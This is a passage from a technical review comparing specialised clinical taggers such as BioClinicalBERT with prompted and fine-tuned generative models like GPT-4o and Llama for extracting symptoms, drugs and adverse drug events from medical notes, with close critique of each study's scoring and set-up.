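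Hu and colleagues reasonably regard GPT-4's result as very promising because it needed only five annotated samples, but that number understates the human work involved. The researchers wrote the third layer by comparing the models' output with an annotated training set, and the second layer came from guidelines that experts had already written. If a hospital started with neither the training set nor the guidelines, its results would be closer to the baseline row of the table.

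### When the tagger has only 100 sentences

BioClinicalBERT might do better simply because it learns from far more annotated text than a prompt can hold. *Few-shot clinical entity recognition in English, French and Spanish* (Naguib, Tannier and Névéol, 2024) tested this by limiting the training data to 100 annotated sentences. It compared 13 prompted generative models with 16 fine-tuned BERT-family models on 14 datasets, some clinical and some general.

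On general text, the prompted models were competitive. On clinical text, the taggers had higher F1 in all three languages, although they were much lighter. Naguib and colleagues concluded that prompting was not yet suitable for routine clinical entity recognition.

This is stronger evidence for taggers than the GPT-4 comparison, because it covers many more collections and removes most of the tagger's advantage in data. It also suggests that the difficulty comes partly from clinical text or clinical annotation rules, since the same prompted models did well elsewhere. But the paper first appeared in February 2024, and its ranking may not hold for later models.

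### Newer tests in German, Spanish and Portuguese

*From BERT to generative AI* (Arzideh, Schäfer and Allende-Cid, 2025) compared specialised taggers with prompted generative models on 2,013 pathology reports and 413 radiology reports from lung cancer patients, annotated by medical students. The best taggers reached an F1 of 0.87 to 0.88 on pathology and up to 0.78 on radiology, while the generative models scored between 0.18 and 0.30. The generative models' extractions were mostly correct, but they missed most of the entities.

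According to a later review, *Domain-specific versus general large language models* (Elvas and Carvalho, 2026), the reports were in German and the generative models were small, among them Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and two German-tuned models of 9 and 12 billion parameters. The review also explains that the generative models did not have to reproduce exact positions in the text, so strict boundaries cannot account for their low scores. Arzideh and colleagues suspect that the models returned too few entities because they had to look for many types at once, and suggest that telling them to return more might help.

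In the review, annotators agreed with one another at an F1 of 0.868 on pathology reports and 0.720 on radiology reports. The best taggers matched or exceeded both figures. A tagger that has learned the reference annotators' habits can match their annotations more closely than a second annotator does, so some of the taggers' lead may come from imitating the annotators rather than from understanding the reports better.

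*Evaluating Spanish Medical Entity Recognition* (Pan, Bernal-Beltrán and colleagues, 2026) covers four Spanish collections, of which only Symptemist concerns symptoms and clinical findings. The researchers prompted open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families in three ways: with no worked examples, with five complete annotated documents, and with instructions to reason step by step. All scores use strict matching and macro averaging.

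| Collection | What annotators marked | Entity types | Best prompted F1 | Best tagger F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meddocan | names, dates and other personal details | 22 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Meddoplace | places | 10 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Meddoprof | occupations | 3 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Symptemist | symptoms, signs and findings | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

On Symptemist, the best prompted model was Llama 3.1 70B with five worked examples. The same model scored around 0.30 without examples or with step-by-step reasoning. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual tagger, scored 0.64. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the smaller generative models, but these still scored below the taggers on every collection.

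The scoring may have put the prompted models at a disadvantage. They returned lists of phrases without positions, but the scoring program compares labels attached to particular words. Any phrase that the software could not locate in the text, or matched to the wrong mention, would count against the model.

The significance tests are also hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues present p-values close to 1 as evidence that the taggers' lead is significant. A p-value near 1 usually means no evidence of a difference, unless they tested only whether the prompted model was better. The ranking is still not much in doubt, because the gaps range from 12 to 51 points.

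#### Real notes from a Lisbon hospital

Elvas and Carvalho also ran their own test, comparing MediAlbertina, a tagger for Portuguese clinical text, with four versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used 20 clinical notes from Hospital de Santa Maria in Lisbon, in which an oncology specialist marked 149 entities of eight types, including diagnoses, symptoms, medications and vital signs. All the models ran on a laptop without a separate graphics processor, so the Llama models were compressed.

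Under a relaxed rule that accepted any answer of the right type whose text contained, or was contained in, the reference text, the results were:

| Model | Entities returned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediAlbertina | 302 | 0.321 | 0.651 | 0.430 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 63 | 0.206 | 0.087 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 119 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 120 | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
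| Llama 3.2 3B | 80 | 0.138 | 0.074 | 0.096 |

Even with only 20 notes, the 95% confidence interval for MediAlbertina's F1 (0.344 to 0.539) is above that of the best Llama model (0.062 to 0.220). MediAlbertina also processed the notes in 79 seconds, while the Llama models took between 30 minutes and two hours.

Elvas and Carvalho describe the Llama models as conservative and attribute their failure mainly to under-extraction, but their counts only partly support this. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct returned 120 entities, compared with 149 in the reference, and only 13 were correct. Returning too few entities can explain at most 29 of its 136 misses, so the main problem was that its answers were wrong.

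The set-up may have caused some of this. The prompt required each entity's start and end position, a format that small models handle badly, and the software treated any answer it could not parse as empty. The researchers also left the context window (how much text a model can take in) at the program's default setting, so a long note might not have fitted alongside the instructions and examples. The result shows that these small, compressed models are a poor choice for this job on a laptop, but it is weak evidence about generative models in general.

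MediAlbertina did not do well either. About two thirds of its extractions were wrong, and its F1 under strict matching was 0.302, compared with a macro F1 of 0.848 on its developers' own test data. The Lisbon researchers had to map its labels to the oncologist's eight types, which probably lowered its accuracy somewhat.

A table in the same paper's literature review lists a strict F1 of 0.593 and a relaxed F1 of 0.861 for Llama 3.1 8B. These are exactly GPT-4's scores on MTSamples and appear to have been copied by mistake, which could mislead readers into thinking that a small open model had matched GPT-4.

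### GPT-4o on forum posts

The main result in the other direction comes from Baroian, who fine-tuned three BERT-type taggers and compared them with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the five entity types in the CADEC forum posts.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.605 |
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.618 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.598 | 0.699 | 0.645 |
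| GPT-4o, long prompt | 0.729 | 0.854 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.835 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 100 examples, long prompt | 0.853 | 0.889 | 0.871 |

GPT-4o with a short prompt scored almost 19 points higher than the best tagger. The scores are comparable only if both kinds of model were tested on the same posts and scored the same way, and the paper does not establish either.

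Baroian tested the taggers on 20% of the collection, or about 250 posts. He does not say how many posts he used to test GPT-4o, which ones they were, or whether they included the CADEC posts used as worked examples or the 100 used for fine-tuning.

Baroian also does not say whether he counted entities or individual labels, though he writes that evaluation was the same for all models. The choice can make a large difference in CADEC, where patients describe reactions in long phrases. For example, if the reference has "severe pain in both hips" and the model labels only "severe pain", scoring each word separately gives a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. Scoring whole entities under strict matching gives an F1 of zero.

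Some signs suggest that the two kinds of model were scored differently. The taggers' results are near the strict scores of about 0.66 that Baroian cites from earlier work on the same collection, which suggests that he scored them on whole entities. In an extra experiment, he asked GPT-4o to label only adverse reactions and reported a precision of 0.869, a recall of 0.887 and an F1 of 0.875. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.878, and the small difference suggests that he averaged this F1 over labels or posts instead of calculating it from pooled entities. He may have scored GPT-4o more leniently in the main comparison too, but this does not prove it.

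GPT-4o's high score is more surprising given how it had to answer. In the long prompt's examples, Baroian had split the posts into word fragments, so that "Lipitor" became "Li ##pit ##or", and the model had to write one label for each fragment. It often wrote the wrong number of labels, and a single missing label can shift all the later ones to the wrong word. In one early answer, it added hundreds of extra labels after the end of the text. Baroian then told it exactly how many labels to write, which helped but did not always work.

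The short prompt produced the best score without fine-tuning, even though it also contains an example that contradicts CADEC's rules. The example labels "mild headache" in "mild headache from Lipitor" as a symptom, but in CADEC a symptom is the reason for taking the drug, so this headache should be an adverse reaction. GPT-4o may have ignored the example or drawn the right rule from its general knowledge.

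Baroian doubts his own results. His taggers scored below those in earlier papers, and he did not tune their training settings. He also cites a 2022 system by Haq and colleagues that reached 0.788 on all CADEC entities after training. GPT-4o's lead with the short prompt shrinks from 19 points to about 4 against that system, though the two may have been scored differently.

Comparisons between GPT-4o's own scores are probably more reliable, since Baroian evaluated all its versions the same way. With the same long prompt, fine-tuning on 100 examples raised F1 from 0.787 to 0.871, mostly by improving precision. The short prompt did better than the long one, whereas GPT-4 on MTSamples improved with each layer added to the prompt. The long prompt may have done worse because it included five full posts, cut into fragments and followed by long strings of labels.

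The CADEC results are not yet good evidence that a prompted GPT-4o beats a well-trained tagger. They do make it plausible that GPT-4o comes much closer to matching such a tagger on forum posts than small Llama models do on hospital notes.

### Why the results disagree

#### The matching rule

On MTSamples, GPT-4 trailed BioClinicalBERT by 4 points under relaxed matching and by 19 under strict matching. The output and the reference were the same in both comparisons, so the matching rule alone accounts for the difference. A paper that reported only the relaxed result would make GPT-4 look much closer to BioClinicalBERT than one that reported only the strict result.

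Taggers also have trouble with exact boundaries. *CardioLM* (2026) describes taggers for heart disease in seven European languages, trained with more than 400,000 clinician-checked annotations. Its developers consider them ready for finding relevant records or selecting patients for a study, where approximate phrases are enough, but think that linking each mention to a code requires more precise boundaries. Strict matching therefore lowers scores for both taggers and prompted models, though a tagger has a chance to learn the annotators' boundaries from its training examples.

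The rule cannot explain everything. The German and Portuguese tests gave generative models very low scores without requiring exact boundaries.

#### The definition of the entity

A prompted model starts with the ordinary meaning of a word such as "symptom", and the annotators may have used a narrower one. *Identifying and Extracting Rare Diseases and Their Phenotypes with Large Language Models* (2024) reports separate scores for four entity types, which makes this effect visible. The ChatGPT results below come from a simple prompt without worked examples, under relaxed matching:

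| Entity type | ChatGPT: precision | ChatGPT: recall | ChatGPT: F1 | BioClinicalBERT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.843 | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.755 |
| Disease | 0.200 | 0.437 | 0.274 | 0.535 |
| Sign | 0.537 | 0.751 | 0.627 | 0.704 |
| Symptom | 0.084 | 0.762 | 0.155 | 0.724 |

ChatGPT matched the specialised tagger, BioClinicalBERT, on rare diseases but performed badly on symptoms. Its recall for symptoms was good, but it returned about nine for every one the annotators had marked. The annotators distinguished symptoms, which a patient feels, from signs, which someone else can observe. Everyday language does not make this distinction, and ChatGPT probably counted many signs as symptoms. With worked examples, it scored slightly higher than BioClinicalBERT on rare diseases (0.778) and signs (0.725).

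The VAERS reports pose a similar problem, because the model has to separate nervous-system adverse events from other adverse events. Assigning the wrong type was among GPT-4's main errors on these reports. Some of the difficulty is in the task itself, since human annotators also agreed less on VAERS than on MTSamples (average F1 of 0.77 against 0.86), and BioClinicalBERT scored lower on VAERS too.

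Some mismatches would matter little to a clinician. The GPT models often marked "a blood sugar level of 40" as a medical problem, while the guidelines classified it as something else. Hu and colleagues argue that such answers are clinically meaningful and that the scoring undervalues them. This is a reasonable point about usefulness, but a database built on one definition would still receive entries based on another.

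Prompts can supply the missing definition. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a full set of guidelines, whereas the prompts that Pan and colleagues published list the entity types and output format but no annotation rules, so the models had to infer the rules from five documents or work without them. This difference in prompts probably explains some of the gap between 0.36 on Symptemist and 0.86 on MTSamples, along with the differences in language, model and matching rule.

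#### The number of entity types

Arzideh and colleagues attribute the generative models' poor recall to the large number of types. Elvas and Carvalho describe an earlier study of nine general collections whose results are consistent with this explanation. In that study, prompted models did much worse on a collection with 168 labels than on one with four. They also lost their advantage over small trained models once more annotated examples were available.

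The Spanish results do not fit a simple rule of this kind, because prompted models did best on Meddocan, which has 22 types, and much worse on Meddoprof, which has three. General models interpret names and dates much as annotators do, so extra types of that sort may add little difficulty. Places and occupations in a medical record need more explanation. Pan and colleagues also attribute the weaker Meddoprof results to the length of its documents. The prompted models received each document whole, while the taggers processed segments of up to 200 tokens.

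Baroian's single-type experiment does not settle the question either. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.875 on adverse reactions alone and 0.831 on all five entity types, but adverse reactions are by far the most common entities in CADEC. Without GPT-4o's score for adverse reactions in the five-type test, we cannot tell whether the simpler task helped or adverse reactions were already easier to extract.

#### Whose annotations the tagger learned from

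The taggers with the highest scores were trained on annotations made for the same collection and under the same rules as the test. A hospital that has annotated its own notes can have this advantage, but MediAlbertina's results in Lisbon suggest that it disappears when the hospital downloads a tagger that someone else trained. None of these studies compared a downloaded tagger with a large generative model that had full guidelines, although many hospitals without annotated notes face roughly that choice. The Lisbon test comes closest, but its generative models were among the smallest in any of these comparisons.

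## What does fine-tuning a generative model change?

Prompted generative models mostly scored lower than taggers on English clinical notes, but after fine-tuning on the same annotated text as the tagger, a generative model with at least 7 billion parameters usually has the higher F1. Its lead over the best tagger ranges from about zero to 12 points. The lead is small when the tagger was trained on many notes from the same hospital as the test notes, and larger on notes from elsewhere and on some collections with long entities. However, the generative model runs 5 to 220 times slower.

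### Instruction tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. In instruction tuning, each example pairs an instruction and an input with the answer the model should write. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, used the input "Ortho Micronor 0.35 MG" and an answer that copies it with tags around the drug's name but not its dose. (Hu also led the earlier GPT-4 prompting study.) Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answer y more probable given the prompt x, by minimising

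loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning on thousands of annotated examples shows the model where the annotators start and end a phrase and which category they choose. A prompt can only describe these choices in words.

Changing every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

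W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. All three of the main comparisons below used QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the original weights to 4 bits each during training.

The small correction may also protect against overfitting. In *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?*, training all the weights of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models gave worse results than QLoRA. The researchers suspect that the fully fine-tuned models fitted the training data too closely.

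### Plenty of notes, few notes and none

Hu, Zuo and their team annotated 1,588 notes from four sources for medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and BioClinicalBERT on 1,413 of the notes and tested them on the other 175. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but the experiments date from 2024. The models worked on one sentence at a time, so Llama could not use its ability to read a whole note. The F1 scores for Llama 3 70B, the strongest model, and for BERT were:

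| Source of test notes | Training notes from that source | Llama, strict | BERT, strict | Llama, relaxed | BERT, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.939 | 0.911 |
| i2b2 2010 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.798 | 0.932 | 0.896 |

Llama led the other model by about one point with more than a thousand training notes from the same source, and by more than seven points on the i2b2 notes, which neither model had trained on. The smaller Llama 3 8B kept most of that lead, with a strict F1 of 0.852.

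Llama's lead over BERT on i2b2 shrinks from seven points under strict matching to 3.6 under relaxed matching, so about half of it comes from differences in phrase boundaries. Based on the published recall figures, BERT missed about 366 of 3,849 entities altogether, and Llama missed about 266. Hu and colleagues write that BERT made fewer boundary errors than Llama, but this is hard to reconcile with their scores, because BERT's F1 fell more than Llama's on all four sources when matching went from relaxed to strict.

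The paper reports every Llama advantage as statistically significant, but this means little for the one-point lead. The researchers seem to have used a rank test to compare two sets of 1,000 resampled scores, and with enough resamples, almost any difference is significant on such a test.

Llama was also clearly better than BERT at linking each entity to modifiers such as "no", "severe" or a dose. On MTSamples, BERT and Llama 3 70B found about the same share of the links (recall of 0.815 and 0.820), but Llama's precision was higher (0.771, compared with 0.570 for BERT). Links between a drug and the harm it caused are harder to find, and fine-tuning affects them differently.

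#### Does Llama need less annotation?

Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs less annotation than BERT and recommend considering it first where a hospital has few annotated notes. One of their supplementary experiments only partly supports this. They trained both kinds of model on only the 25 MIMIC-III notes and tested them on all four sources. Llama had a large lead in strict F1 only on the UT Physicians notes (0.761 against 0.661 for BERT). The scores were close on MIMIC-III (0.819 and 0.818), MTSamples (0.808 and 0.804) and i2b2 (0.793 and 0.783). The caption identifies the Llama model as Llama 3 70B, but the table itself lists Llama 2 7B.

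Together, the two experiments suggest a different explanation for the i2b2 result. Llama seems to have learned something from one institution's notes that it could apply at another, while BERT mostly learned to handle the notes of the institution it was trained on, UT Physicians. When the training set grew from 25 notes to 1,413, with nearly all the extra notes coming from UT Physicians, BERT's F1 on i2b2 rose only from 0.783 to 0.798, while Llama's rose from 0.793 to at least 0.846. A hospital with only 25 annotated notes can therefore expect little benefit from switching to Llama, unless it can add a large annotated collection from elsewhere.

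Other studies got good results from a few hundred examples, but they didn't compare the tuned model with a tagger trained on the same data. Baroian improved GPT-4o's F1 on forum posts by 8 points with 100 examples, while his taggers were trained on about 800 posts. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* tuned Gemma 2 27B, an open model, on 500 Japanese primary-care notes. The tuned model reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.875 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model prompted with a few examples. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.035 to 0.140, so the two may be equally good. An open model that only matches a commercial one is still useful to a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company. A tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.084 lower than the 27-billion one, a difference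 unlikely to be due to chance.

### Moving to another hospital's notes

The i2b2 test is a fairly easy test of how well a model handles notes from a new hospital. The same team annotated all four sources under one set of rules, so only the writing changed. Part of the i2b2 collection also comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which supplied the MIMIC-III notes in the training data.

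*Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems* reports a harder test in Japanese. The researchers trained a general-purpose Japanese BERT and a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 8B to find disease names in published case reports, then tested them on progress notes. They also did the reverse. Both collections followed the same annotation guidelines, and the scores are strict F1:

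| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| case reports | case reports | 0.737 | 0.784 |
| case reports | progress notes | 0.598 | 0.698 |
| progress notes | progress notes | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| progress notes | case reports | 0.555 | 0.672 |

Llama led by 2 to 5 points on familiar text and by 10 to 12 points on unfamiliar text. Both models were much less accurate on unfamiliar text, so a hospital that relied on the familiar-text score would overestimate either of them. GPT-4o, given guidelines and one annotated note, scored 0.499 on the progress notes. The fine-tuned Llama scored 20 points higher, even though it had never been trained on a progress note.

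Ten physicians wrote the progress notes by each rewriting the same ten exam-style cases in the style they use at work, so the notes are not real records. This design isolates the effect of writing style well, and Llama's scores varied less between physicians than BERT's did. But with only ten cases, a model trained on some of the progress notes was probably tested on cases that were also in its training data. The scores of 0.797 and 0.819 are therefore likely to be too high, and the drop from them is likely to be overstated.

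### Nine models on Japanese case reports

Han and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison, with 113 entity categories. Many categories also specify whether a finding concerns the patient or someone else, or whether it improved or worsened. The researchers trained two BERT taggers and nine open generative models on the same 1,672 sentences and tested them on 433 others. They also tested the generative models before any tuning. The table shows relaxed F1 for the taggers and six of the nine models:

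| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned, 900-token limit | Fine-tuned, larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.273 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.337 | 0.830 | 0.908 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.319 | 0.830 | 0.907 |
| SIP-jmed 13B | 0.025 | 0.822 | 0.899 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B | 0.038 | 0.819 | 0.882 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 1.8B | 0.017 | 0.781 | 0.833 |
| *NICT-BERT* | | 0.841 (no limit) | |
| *UTH-BERT* | | 0.836 (no limit) | |

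Without fine-tuning, MedGemma scored highest, at 0.337. The prompt listed 109 category names, such as "quality_progress-improve-patient", without definitions or worked examples, which left unclear what many of them covered. MedGemma returned about 18 entities per sentence, compared with 30 in the reference, and fewer than half of those it returned were correct. Qwen3.6 35B, a newer model tested only with prompts, scored 0.300.

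After fine-tuning, and when allowed enough output length to complete their answers, all eight models with 13 billion or more parameters beat both taggers. Llama 3.3 70B beat the better tagger by 7 points under relaxed matching and 8 under strict matching (0.880 against 0.803), with higher precision and recall. The 1.8-billion-parameter model did about as well as the taggers.

Performance was weak in some categories despite high overall scores. Med42 70B, another of the tuned models, had an F1 of 0.95 on drugs, compared with 0.81 for UTH-BERT. But it identified only 41% of findings about people other than the patient, such as relatives, and UTH-BERT was better at recognising that something had increased (0.81 against 0.67).

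#### Why the output limit changed the ranking

At the 900-token limit, all nine generative models scored below both taggers. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens (2,600 for the two LLM-jp-3.1 models) increased F1 by 0.052 to 0.085 without changing the models' weights.

At the lower limit, the software cut off the generative models' answers for 79 to 87 of the 433 sentences, depending on the model. These long sentences had about 80 entities each, compared with 18 in the others, so they contained half of all the entities in the test. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 50 entries in 900 tokens, or 18 tokens per entry. It found 58% of the entities in the sentences where its answer was cut off and 93% in the rest. Its precision was almost the same in both groups because the entries it wrote before the cutoff were mostly correct.

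Long sentences might also be harder to interpret, which would lower recall at any token limit. UTH-BERT can be used to test this because it labels every word, so its output is never cut off. Its recall was 0.80 on nearly the same set of long sentences and 0.85 on the others. The difficulty of long sentences therefore explains a few points of the generative models' loss of recall at 900 tokens, and the cut-off explains most of it.

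Testing only the lower limit would have led researchers to conclude that taggers were better. Low recall from a generative model is hard to interpret unless researchers report the limit and how many answers reached it.

#### Why forcing valid JSON barely helped

Han and colleagues also tried to improve the untuned models by restricting their output to valid JSON and the listed categories. This changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of the nine models. There was little to correct because MedGemma, Gemma and Llama 3.3 already produced readable JSON for all 433 sentences, and only about 3% of MedGemma's entries had an unlisted category. Most of MedGemma's errors were valid entries with the wrong words or category, which the restriction allows.

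The other two models, LLM-jp-4 32B and SIP-jmed 13B, write out their reasoning before they answer. The constraint blocked this reasoning, and LLM-jp-4's F1 fell from 0.150 to zero. When the researchers let it reason freely and constrained only the final answer, it scored 0.172. In an early trial, for 334 sentences, LLM-jp-4 produced blank space, which JSON permits between items, until it reached the limit.

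#### Why medical models had no steady advantage

Extra medical training did not consistently raise scores after fine-tuning. Three of the nine models had this training, and the researchers compared each with a similar general model. SIP-jmed scored 0.007 to 0.008 higher than LLM-jp-3.1 13B in each of three training runs. MedGemma scored higher than Gemma in two runs and lower in one. Med42 scored 0.004 lower than Llama 3.3 in all three. Among the taggers, NICT-BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, scored slightly higher than UTH-BERT, which was trained on Japanese clinical records.

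Fine-tuning most likely helps because the 1,672 annotated sentences teach a model this collection's categories and boundaries, which general medical text does not. Large general models have presumably already been trained on a lot of medical text. Without fine-tuning, extra medical training sometimes made performance worse. Med42 scored 0.137 lower than Llama 3.3, and about 15% of its entries had a category that was not on the list, compared with 4% for Llama. The extra training seems to have made Med42 worse at following instructions.

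Three pairs are too few to show that medical training never helps, and it does help taggers on biomedical abstracts. In *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?*, BiomedBERT, which was pretrained only on such abstracts, beat an ordinary BERT of the same size by 5 points on the BioRED dataset.

The case reports in this test are published articles, which are more carefully written than hospital notes. The scoring also did not depend on where each mention appeared in the text.

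### Long entities and exact positions

The 2025 comparison by Obeidat, Al Nahian and Kavuluru did check positions, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote BIO labels as a tagger does. The researchers used larger taggers than the other studies, with 336 to 435 million parameters, and set QLoRA to train a similar number of weights. Four of the five collections consist of biomedical abstracts, and Reddit-Impacts contains posts about drug use. The table gives the strict F1 of the best tagger and the best generative model, for all entities and for those of three or more words:

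| Collection | Tagger, all | Generative, all | Long entities in test | Tagger, long | Generative, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 0.889 | 0.907 | 964 | 0.847 | 0.817 |
| BioRED | 0.891 | 0.886 | 567 | 0.771 | 0.806 |
| JNLPBA | 0.736 | 0.757 | 2,576 | 0.703 | 0.720 |
| ChemProt | 0.507 | 0.530 | 1,023 | 0.474 | 0.512 |
| Reddit-Impacts | 0.238 | 0.317 | 45 | 0.180 | 0.435 |

The generative models led by about 2 points on three collections and by 8 on Reddit-Impacts, and tied on BioRED. The Reddit-Impacts result is fragile because the test set has only 80 entities. The lead on that set shrinks to one point under relaxed matching, which in this study also ignored the entity type.

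Generative models have a less consistent advantage on long entities than the researchers suggest when they call them clear winners. BiomedBERT beat both generative models by at least 3 points on long entities in BC5CDR, which covers chemicals and diseases and is the closest of the five collections to drug-safety work. On Reddit-Impacts, Llama scored 0.435 on long entities and Mistral only 0.152, so the apparent advantage there depends on one model and 45 phrases. Generative models had a modest advantage of 2 to 4 points on the other three collections. Patients often describe a drug's effects in long phrases, but none of these collections can establish whether generative models are better at extracting ADEs described this way.

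The comparison may slightly underrate the generative models, since the researchers could try many more training settings for the taggers. The two studies of clinical text probably overrate them, because they used older taggers. BioClinicalBERT dates from 2019, and the two Japanese taggers are also small models of an older type. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) presents a newer clinical tagger that accepts 8,192 tokens and beat other BERT-type models on four of five tasks. None of these comparisons tests it against a tuned Llama on the same notes, so some of Llama's lead may come from being compared with older models.

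### What the extra accuracy costs

Hu and colleagues report that BERT was up to 28 times faster than the Llama models. This figure compares the total time for all 175 test notes, which was 2.2 hours for the 70-billion-parameter Llama models and 0.08 hours for BERT. For Llama 3 70B, the ratio was about 20 on the UT Physicians notes and about 50 on MTSamples. The larger Llama models also needed two graphics processors (Nvidia A100s) while BERT needed one, so the ratio in processor time is roughly double the ratio in elapsed time.

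Scaling up the published totals shows what this would mean for a hospital with a million notes:

| Model | Processors | Seconds per note | Time for a million notes | Energy for 175 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.7 | 20 days | 0.03 kWh |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8.9 | 103 days | 0.14 kWh |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 45 | 524 days | 0.81 kWh |

More or newer processors would shorten all of these times. Even the largest model is fast enough for a ward that extracts entries from a few hundred notes a day, although a clinician might not want to wait 45 seconds for one note. Training Llama 3 8B took 39 processor-hours, compared with 97 for BERT, because Llama 3 8B went through the data twice and BERT went through it 20 times. Training Llama 3 70B took 274 processor-hours.

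The output format also affects speed, and writing a label for every word is slow. In the 2025 comparison, Llama took 9.6 seconds per test item on BioRED, about 220 times as long as the BERT taggers, which took 0.04 seconds. BioRED's items were about four times as long as those in the other collections, and some of its labels were long, such as "DiseaseOrPhenotypicFeature", which the model had to write in several pieces each time. Shorter labels would have reduced the delay. On the other collections, the generative models were about 62 to 87 times slower than the BERT taggers.

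Hu and colleagues recommend BERT when a hospital already has many annotated notes of its own, and the one-point difference they found supports this. For notes from several hospitals, Llama 3 8B seems the better choice because it keeps about three quarters of the larger model's lead on i2b2 in a fifth of the running time.

Another way to limit the cost is to use a large model only once, to label training notes for a small tagger. *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (2025) did this with Gemini and OpenAI models and two medical vocabularies, on more than 3,300 notes. The resulting BERT taggers found drugs, diseases and symptoms about as well as the large models, while running 12 times faster than GPT-4o and costing 85 times less. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, taggers trained on Llama 2's labels and 50 human-annotated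 notes came within 2 to 6% of a BERT trained on the full annotated set. A tagger trained this way will also learn the large model's mistakes, so someone still has to annotate enough notes by hand to measure them.

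## How well do models identify adverse drug events?

Models identify ADEs much less reliably than they identify drugs or disorders. On the n2c2 discharge summaries, the best tagger that Prioleau and colleagues trained had an F1 of 0.95 for drugs and 0.55 for ADEs. GPT-4o scored 0.52 on linking drugs to ADEs in *Relationship Extraction for Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Notes*, a May 2026 preprint. Models do better when the note describes the harm in words that imply a cause, or when someone has marked the drug and the disorder in advance.

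### Why an ADE is harder to find than a disorder

A model can extract "dry cough" from the invented lisinopril note as a disorder just by recognising a symptom, but to extract it as an ADE, it must also find lisinopril and determine that the writer blamed the drug for the cough. The symptom's name helps little with this. Kopacheva, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Text Using Fine-Tuned Clinical Language Models*, trained a Swedish clinical BERT model to find and link entities in 395 notes from Karolinska University Hospital. Its errors on both ADEs and indications included pain, swelling and "allergic reaction".

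ADEs are also rare. The Swedish researchers chose notes with a diagnosis code for drug harm, but only 62% of the notes explicitly described an ADE. In their test set, only 156 of the 5,828 candidate pairs (2.7%) were ADEs. If a model wrongly linked 2% of the other pairs, it would add 113 false ADEs.

Clinical notes can mention a drug far from the harm it caused. Wu and colleagues found that the 15 words on either side of a drug name in the n2c2 summaries included about 80% of the drug's ADEs. BERT performed worse when given more text to catch the rest. Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly its average precision across levels of recall, fell from 0.67 with 15 words on each side to 0.31 with 100, probably because the wider window brought in old diagnoses and other prescriptions.

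Writers often leave the link unstated, as in the lisinopril note. The Swedish results suggest how much an explicit phrase helps. The annotators marked "ADE cues", such as "side effect" or "hypersensitivity", as separate entities. With the entities already marked, the model linked drugs to these cues with an F1 of 0.82, but linked drugs to the disorders they had caused with an F1 of only 0.70, even though the collection had nearly four times as many examples of the second task. The cues came from a list of about 130 terms, while the collection contained 976 different disorders and 1,533 different findings.

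### How an overall score hides a low ADE score

Three systems tested on the n2c2 summaries, two of them from earlier work that Prioleau and colleagues cite, show how far the two scores can diverge:

| System | Year | Overall F1 | ADE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of older neural networks | 2020 | 0.929 | 0.388 |
| MC-DRE, built on PubMedBERT | 2023 | 0.984 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2026 | 0.830 | 0.548 |

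The n2c2 entities include doses, routes and frequencies, which are far more common than ADEs and follow regular patterns, so a system can miss most of the ADEs and still score above 0.9 overall.

RoBERTa-large's overall score has this problem even though it is a macro average, because one of its three classes was "other", meaning everything except drugs and ADEs. The published figures imply an F1 of about 0.997 on that class. The Swedish study has a similar problem. Its macro F1 of 0.813 for links averages five classes, including "no relation", where the F1 works out to about 0.98. The other four average 0.77, and the ADE link had the lowest score of all.

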